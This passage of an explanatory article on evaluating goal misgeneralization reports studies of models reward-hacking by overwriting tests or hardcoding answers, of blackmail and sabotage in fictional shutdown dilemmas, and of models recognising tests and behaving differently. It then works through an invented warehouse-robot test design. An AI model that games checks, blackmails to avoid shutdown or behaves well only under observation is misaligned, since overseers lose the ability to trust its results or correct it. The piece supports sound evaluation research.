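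Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) do control it in *Countdown-Code*. In their arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. Training uses a *proxy reward*, which is 1 if the test passes. The researchers separately calculate a *true reward*, which is 1 if the arithmetic is right. The model has cheated if the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

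Of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, which is common practice, and about 1.2% of those had passed by cheating. After this initial training, several models that had not cheated before began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in over 96% of puzzles, while a Llama model of similar size almost never cheated after the same initial training.

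The demonstrations also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B replaced the test with one that always passes. A smaller Qwen model that had discovered cheating without demonstrations left the test alone and changed the target number to one it could reach.

For the held-out part of the study, Khalifa and colleagues tested the trained models on HumanEval and a set of LeetCode problems, which ask for ordinary programs. The models could see up to three tests for each problem, and the rest were hidden. Another language model looked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them. The researchers found that cheating carried over to these tasks, and that reinforcement learning had increased it.

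Writing in the expected answers is a different trick from replacing the test, so the models seem to have learned something broader than one edit to one file, such as "make the visible check pass." Training rewarded exactly this, so it isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense. Loss of skill could also have contributed. As cheating became prevalent in the puzzles, some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously found, and a model that has become worse at programming may be more likely to copy answers.

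Learning to cheat may affect a model's behaviour beyond other coding tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat in a company's real training environments also began to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces the effect in a simple open environment, with four or five training runs per condition. Models that learned to cheat misbehaved more on separate tests. The effect was smaller after training in cheat-resistant versions of the environment, which suggests that the cheating itself was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

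The effect was also smaller with *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt presents the cheating as acceptable. Training the model first on documents meant to give it a suitable belief did not protect it, although tests suggested that it had adopted the belief.

### Testing alignment training on unfamiliar situations

Held-out tests can also show whether training against misbehaviour works outside the situations it covers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas. In one, an agent reading a company's email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, the agent could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

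Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers trained copies of it on different kinds of data, mostly by having them imitate written responses.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
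| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

To get the explanations, the researchers added instructions about ethics to the prompt when they generated the responses, then removed those instructions before training. The final behaviour in the dilemmas was good in both versions, so the difference between 15% and 3% comes from what the AI wrote about its reasons.

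The advice data differs most from the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas. But the answers had to be good. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

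Training on the larger set of explained examples and training on the advice worked equally well on the dilemmas, but their results differed on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training had included such dilemmas, rarely resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from the dilemmas.

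Two different rules can fit the same training data. "Decline the bait in stories like this one" and "act on these principles" both lead to good behaviour in every training dilemma and in test dilemmas of the same kind. The audit included situations where only the second rule does. Testing only on new dilemmas from the same generator would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

By a strict standard, even the original dilemmas were not fully held out, because Kutasov and colleagues used them to compare many versions of the training data. Some of the drop from 22% to 1% could come from choosing data that did well on those dilemmas. The audit is better evidence, as long as nobody also used its results to choose the data.

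Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles through other kinds of text, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, few of which involved blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in related experiments the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't claim that any of this training would stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that rewards cheating.

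### What is unseen for a pretrained model?

In studies of language-model agents, "unseen" means only that the later stage of training left the environment out. The model may have encountered descriptions of it earlier, when it was trained on a large part of the internet. A CoinRun agent starts with a random network, so its designers know every level it has encountered. WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, however, had all been public for at least two years when Qwen2.5 appeared in 2024. The larger Qwen model scored 67 in BabyAI before Xi and colleagues trained it on anything, and it is unclear whether that score came from general skill or from text about BabyAI in its earlier training data.

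Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. Freshly generated levels, like the grids and datasets above, offer similar protection. But neither method can make the *type* of situation new. Many science fiction stories are about an AI that resists being switched off, and Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the test as the beginning of such a story and continued it in the usual way. In one scenario, Claude misbehaved much more when the AI had a different name. A model can therefore follow a familiar pattern of behaviour even in a scenario that nobody has written before.

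This makes the source of a bad choice harder to trace. The robot in the parcel warehouse could only have come to prefer red doors through its own training. When a language model pursues a useless key or attempts blackmail, the tendency may come from rewards, from imitation during fine-tuning or from text it read.

### Models that recognize a test

A language model may also work out that it is being tested. Suppose it recognizes the test in a share $r$ of runs, and misbehaves at a rate $g$ when it does and $f$ when it doesn't. The measured rate is

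$$rg + (1-r)f.$$

Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 10% of the time otherwise. The measured rate of misbehavior would be 2%, while users who never make the model suspect a test would see a rate of 10%. The measured rate can also be too high. A model that realizes the blackmail scenario is fictional might play along, and if it misbehaves in 30% of the tests it recognizes ($g$ = 30%), the measured rate would be 26%.

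When an agent recognizes a test, the goals "behave well" and "behave well when tested" lead to the same behavior, so the test can't distinguish between them. Adding more tests that the agent can recognize doesn't help, just as adding mazes with the cheese in the corner didn't help distinguish between goals in the maze experiments.

There is good evidence that models carry information about whether a prompt is a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models by training a simple classifier on each one's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier at the best layer of every model would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the models conclude they are being tested, because test prompts also differ from ordinary ones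 in style and subject, and the classifier could be detecting only those differences.

A model's writing is a poor guide to what it has noticed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely mentioned being tested, but notes that they may sometimes know without writing it, and that companies show outsiders only part of the models' reasoning. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that translates internal activations into sentences. The translations showed unstated suspicion of a test more often in test transcripts than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made a test more realistic. Nobody can check these translations against what the model believed.

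Researchers disagree about how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence:

- Abdelnabi and Salem strengthened or weakened a model's internal signs of test awareness. Its behaviour on safety tests changed, but the size and even the direction of the change varied between models.
- Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, and this changed how often it acted covertly.
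- Knecht and colleagues made similar changes in open reasoning models and found small effects at most.

The post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* cites a contrary result from the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, who found that stated awareness of being tested makes newer open models look safer than they are. The results may differ partly because the experiments changed different things. Deleting a sentence about being tested from a model's reasoning may not remove the underlying suspicion, so such edits could have a small effect even if unstated awareness has a larger one.

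A model can also recognize a test without acting on that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognizing a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it varied independently. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't establish that a test result is wrong, but it removes a reason to trust a good one. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognize the tests.

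Evaluators have tried to work around models' ability to recognise tests. When Anthropic selected case studies from one set of audits, it chose transcripts in which the model didn't say it was in a test, while acknowledging that this is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Because they had trained the model to behave differently, they knew what the correct result was. With an ordinary model, an evaluator who makes the same adjustment and sees new misbehaviour has to work out whether the adjustment revealed it or caused it.

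## How would such a test be built from start to finish?

The robot and results in this example are invented. The robot works in a simulated warehouse where every level holds two parcels, one with a painted mark. It picks up a parcel and carries it to the loading bay, which ends the episode. It earns a reward of 1 for the marked parcel and 0 for the other. In every training level, the marked parcel is also heavier than the other and nearer the bay. The designers want to know which parcel the robot will deliver when the mark, the greater weight and the shorter distance no longer all belong to the same parcel.

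The robot can see both parcels and read their weights from the start, so an odd choice can't come from a wrong guess about where a parcel is.

### Crossing the cues

The designers first list the goals that would have earned full reward in training. Three obvious ones are to deliver the marked parcel, to deliver the heavier parcel and to deliver the parcel nearer the bay. They then build levels with one parcel to the robot's left and one to its right, equally far from its starting point. Each of the three cues can belong to either parcel, which gives eight kinds of level, or cells.

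| Cell | Marked parcel | Heavier parcel | Parcel nearer the bay | Goal that the cell separates from the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Left | Left | None |
| 2 | Left | Left | Right | Nearer |
| 3 | Left | Right | Left | Heavier |
| 4 | Left | Right | Right | Marked |
| 5 | Right | Left | Left | Marked |
| 6 | Right | Left | Right | Heavier |
| 7 | Right | Right | Left | Nearer |
| 8 | Right | Right | Right | None |

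Training used only cells 1 and 8. Cells 4 and 5 are the hardest test of the intended goal, because the mark is on one parcel and both proxies point to the other. A robot that takes whichever parcel has more cues would deliver the marked parcel in every cell except these two.

If the robot fails in cells 4 and 5, the designers need the other cells to find out why. A robot that seeks the heavier parcel succeeds in cells 2 and 7 but fails in 3 and 6, and one that seeks the nearer parcel does the reverse. The cells also come in mirror-image pairs, such as 4 and 5. A robot that always turns left would succeed in one cell of each pair and fail in the other, so the designers wouldn't mistake its habit for a preference about parcels.

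### Matched controls

Separating the cues also changes the job. In training the robot carried heavy parcels over short distances, but in cell 4 it has to carry a light one over a long distance. It might drop the parcel or run out of time.

For each level in cells 4 and 5, the designers therefore make a copy without the unmarked parcel. The marked parcel is then also the heaviest and the nearest, so all three goals call for delivering it. These pairs of levels resemble the paired driving routes described earlier but match more closely, because the delivery itself doesn't change. If the robot delivers the light parcel when it is alone but leaves it behind when a heavier one is available, a weak grip doesn't explain the failure.

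The robot doesn't need to detect the mark in these copies, so they don't show whether it can. To find out, the designers add levels where the two parcels weigh the same and lie equally far from the bay. If the robot usually takes the marked parcel in these levels, it must be detecting the mark. If it takes that parcel half the time, it may be unable to see the mark or may be ignoring it.

### Checking that levels are solvable

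A route-planning program checks that the robot could deliver either parcel within the time limit. Both parcels need checking because a robot that couldn't reach the other parcel might take the marked one for that reason alone. In some test levels of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, walls cut off the cheese. The paper used the return of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the best return to expect, which is harder to interpret than a known maximum.

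A planner has the full floor plan, so its success doesn't show that the robot's own sensors are good enough. ARC Prize Foundation checked its puzzle games by having ten members of the public try each one, and considered only games that at least two of them completed on their first attempt. It also ran random players for up to a million steps to find levels that could be won by accident, and aimed for a random success rate of no more than 1 in 10,000. The warehouse levels can't meet that standard, since a robot driving at random will sometimes deliver something, but the designers can measure how often this happens.

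### Keeping templates and assets apart

The generator in this example has many templates, each a routine that lays out shelves in a particular style. New seeds aren't enough to keep the test separate from training, because a template used for both can create the same shortcut in both, such as the gap in the shelves described earlier.

The designers therefore divide the templates, shelf models and floor textures into three groups before they generate anything: one for training, one for developing the test, and one for the final test. Gerstenecker and colleagues also keep their test scenarios out of training, but they allow pretraining on outside data because they consider it impractical to trace its contents. The mark should stay the same in every group, because a new design would test whether the robot recognizes unfamiliar marks, which is a different question.

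The designers can look at the development levels as often as they like, fix faults in them and audit them for leakage. They also reserve one family of levels, warehouses with circular shelving, and nobody looks at these or runs a robot in them until the end. The planner can check the reserved levels automatically.

*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during pretraining, shows how strict such a reserve can be. The researchers set aside three random seeds for a replication before training any models with them. They then trained the models but did not evaluate, inspect or plot them. They also stated in advance which result would refute their claim about unfamiliar sentences, and barred themselves from adding seeds after seeing a result.

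The warehouse designers could write down a similar rule, such as giving up the claim that the robot seeks marked parcels if it delivers the wrong parcel in more than 5% of the levels in cells 4 and 5.

### How many levels?

Suppose the robot makes no wrong deliveries in $n$ independent levels. If its true rate of wrong deliveries is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that probability to 5% gives an upper bound with 95% confidence:

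$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 300 levels, the bound is about 1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

The bound applies only to levels from the same distribution as the 300, and a level counts toward the 300 only if it could have revealed the failure. If the designers spread 300 levels evenly over the eight cells, only 75 would fall in cells 4 and 5, and the bound for those cells would be about 4%. They therefore generate 300 levels for cells 4 and 5 alone.

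The levels must also be independent. If the simulator has no randomness and the robot always takes its most probable action, 300 episodes on one level are the same episode 300 times. Even with randomness, repeats only show how reliable the robot is on that level. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) covers the equivalent case of a language model that answers each test question several times. In an idealized example where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, repeating every question can remove at most two thirds of the variance in the average score. The rest comes from which questions are in the test.

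Levels from one template have a milder version of this problem. If a robot misreads one layout of long aisles, it will probably misread others like it. A standard correction is Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives as

$$1 + \rho(m-1),$$

where $m$ is the number of levels per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on levels that share one. Dividing the number of levels by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size. The table applies this to 300 levels without a wrong delivery.

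| Templates | Levels from each | Upper bound if $\rho = 0$ | If $\rho = 0.2$ | If $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 60 | 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 30 | 1% | 7% | 26% |

The designers can't estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. They have to take a value from the development levels or assume the worst-case value.

The correction can be large. DROP, a reading test in Miller's paper, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for shared passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that the usual corrections need about 50 groups to be reliable. The warehouse designers settle on 60 templates with five levels each.

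### How many training runs?

These bounds describe one trained robot. To learn whether the training method tends to produce robots with the right goal, the designers have to repeat the training with different random seeds and count each run as one observation. Testing a single robot on more levels can't replace this. Keshari, for example, tested each trained agent on three sets of randomly drawn levels but never combined them as independent tests, because the same network had played all three.

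Runs may differ in ways that don't show up in training or ordinary tests. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models that differed only in their random seeds performed alike in training and on familiar kinds of examples. Unfamiliar examples showed that some had settled on one of two possible rules, while others kept switching between rules as training continued. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) found a similar split in an image task. The five runs of each set-up differed only in the order of the training data, but in the two best set-ups, one or two runs did much worse than the rest on unfamiliar images.

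Standard guidance on reinforcement learning experiments gives an idea of how many runs are needed. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a simple control task where about 5% of training runs went badly wrong. Ten runs would miss this problem about 60% of the time. In that case, about 20 runs were enough to show how much results varied, and 30 to estimate the average well. The same arithmetic applies to a robot that occasionally learns the wrong goal:

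| Training runs | Chance of missing a fault that affects 5% of runs | Upper bound if no run has the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 10% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |

Recommendations for the number of runs vary because they serve different purposes. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that uncertainty about the average score shrank quickly up to five runs and slowly after that. But on two of its tasks, the uncertainty interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20, because the first three happened to agree. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, checked how often such intervals contain the true value and recommends at least 100 runs per method and environment. Neither number was chosen with rare goals in mind.

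Averages over runs can also hide a wrong goal. Suppose 27 of 30 robots almost always deliver the marked parcel and three almost always deliver the heavier one. The average success rate in cells 4 and 5 would be about 90%, which describes none of the robots. The interquartile mean, a common summary that drops the best and worst quarters of the runs, would exclude all three faulty robots and give a nearly perfect score. A clearer report would state that three of 30 runs had the wrong goal and give a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 26% for how often the method produces one.

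Maps of behaviour have the same limitation if they come from one run. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* maps blind spots for only the first of eight training runs in each setting, so another run might have blind spots elsewhere.

### Reading the results

The next table gives invented results for three robots. Each number is a count of levels in which the robot delivered the marked parcel, except in the column for cells 4 and 5, which gives separate counts for the marked parcel, the unmarked parcel and no delivery. A robot driving at random delivers any given parcel about 10% of the time.

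| Robot | Marked parcel alone (300 levels) | Cells 1 and 8 (100) | Cells 4 and 5 (300) | Cells 2 and 7 (100) | Cells 3 and 6 (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 297 | 99 | 296 / 0 / 4 | 99 | 98 |
| B | 295 | 98 | 6 / 291 / 3 | 97 | 3 |
| C | 33 | 11 | 29 / 34 / 237 | 12 | 9 |

Robot A has the right goal, as far as these levels can show. It never delivered the wrong parcel in cells 4 and 5, and it failed to make a delivery four times, close to the three failures when the marked parcel was alone. With 60 templates, the upper bound on its rate of wrong deliveries is between 1% and 5%, depending on $\rho$. The results don't rule out that Robot A seeks anything with paint on it, because no level had a paint-stained parcel.

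Robot B has a wrong goal. It nearly always delivers the light parcel when it is the only parcel, but nearly always leaves it behind in cells 4 and 5. It succeeds in cells 2 and 7 but fails in 3 and 6, so it chooses by weight rather than distance. If it also takes the marked parcel in 85 of 100 levels where weight and distance are equal, it can detect the mark but mostly acts on it only when the parcels weigh the same.

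Robot C drives well in the training floor plans, but in these warehouses it does no better than random driving, even when all the cues agree or the marked parcel is alone. The results therefore don't show what its goal is. The designers could rebuild all eight cells in the training floor plans and test the robot there.

Someone who looked only at the return in cells 4 and 5, which is 2% for Robot B and 10% for Robot C, might conclude that B was less capable.

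### What to report

Readers need enough detail to judge which goals the test separated and how much evidence there is. A report on the warehouse test should state:

- the intended goal, the rival goals and the cells that separate them;
- how the designers divided the templates and assets, and who had seen or used the final levels beforehand;
- how they checked that levels were solvable, with the results on the matched controls and the return of a random policy on the same levels;
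- how often the robot delivered the marked parcel, the other parcel or neither, for each cell;
- the separate numbers of training runs, templates, levels and episodes per level (Miller likewise asks for the number of groups beside the number of questions);
- the result of every training run, including any that the designers discarded;
- which saved version of the network they tested, how it chose its actions, and which random seeds they used in the evaluation;
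- which analyses they planned before seeing any results.

Keshari calls the analysis "pre-specified" rather than pre-registered because the study's analysis plan came after a first look at the data.

### Cost and wear

Hand-built families are expensive. To make its puzzle games, ARC Prize Foundation set up a game studio and wrote a game engine. It tested 414 candidate games on 486 people and ended up with 135 in the benchmark. Each person received at least $115 per session, so participation fees alone came to roughly $56,000 or more. Running a leading AI model on the whole benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars more. Warehouse templates would be cheaper because they share one set of rules, but someone still has to design 60 of them for the final test and more for the reserved family.

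The test also becomes less reliable each time the designers act on its results. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, all randomly labeled, so no method could truly exceed 50% accuracy. They then used both sets to pick 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables, and a classifier built from those 500 scored over 63% on the held-out set.

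Restricting access to the held-out data limits overfitting from repeated use. A program compares each result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added, and it stops answering after a set number of such cases. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) says that the worst-case error after $k$ uses of $n$ test items grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$ with ordinary reuse, but roughly like $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ with this kind of protection. Going from one use to 100 would multiply the error by ten with ordinary reuse and by about three with protection.

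A reused test set can lose its reliability much more slowly than in the worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that researchers who built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10 found little or no overfitting from years of reuse. Scores fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one.

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that leading models had trained, deliberately or not, on large numbers of puzzles like its earlier ones. While solving one of the foundation's earlier puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

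The warehouse test would become less useful in a similar way if the designers used it to repair Robot B. The obvious repair is to train the robot on levels like cells 3 to 6, where the marked parcel is the lighter one. The designers could then no longer use those cells to find out what the robot does when it first meets a conflict between cues. To test that, they would have to find another property that every marked parcel in training happened to share, and build levels that separate it from the mark.
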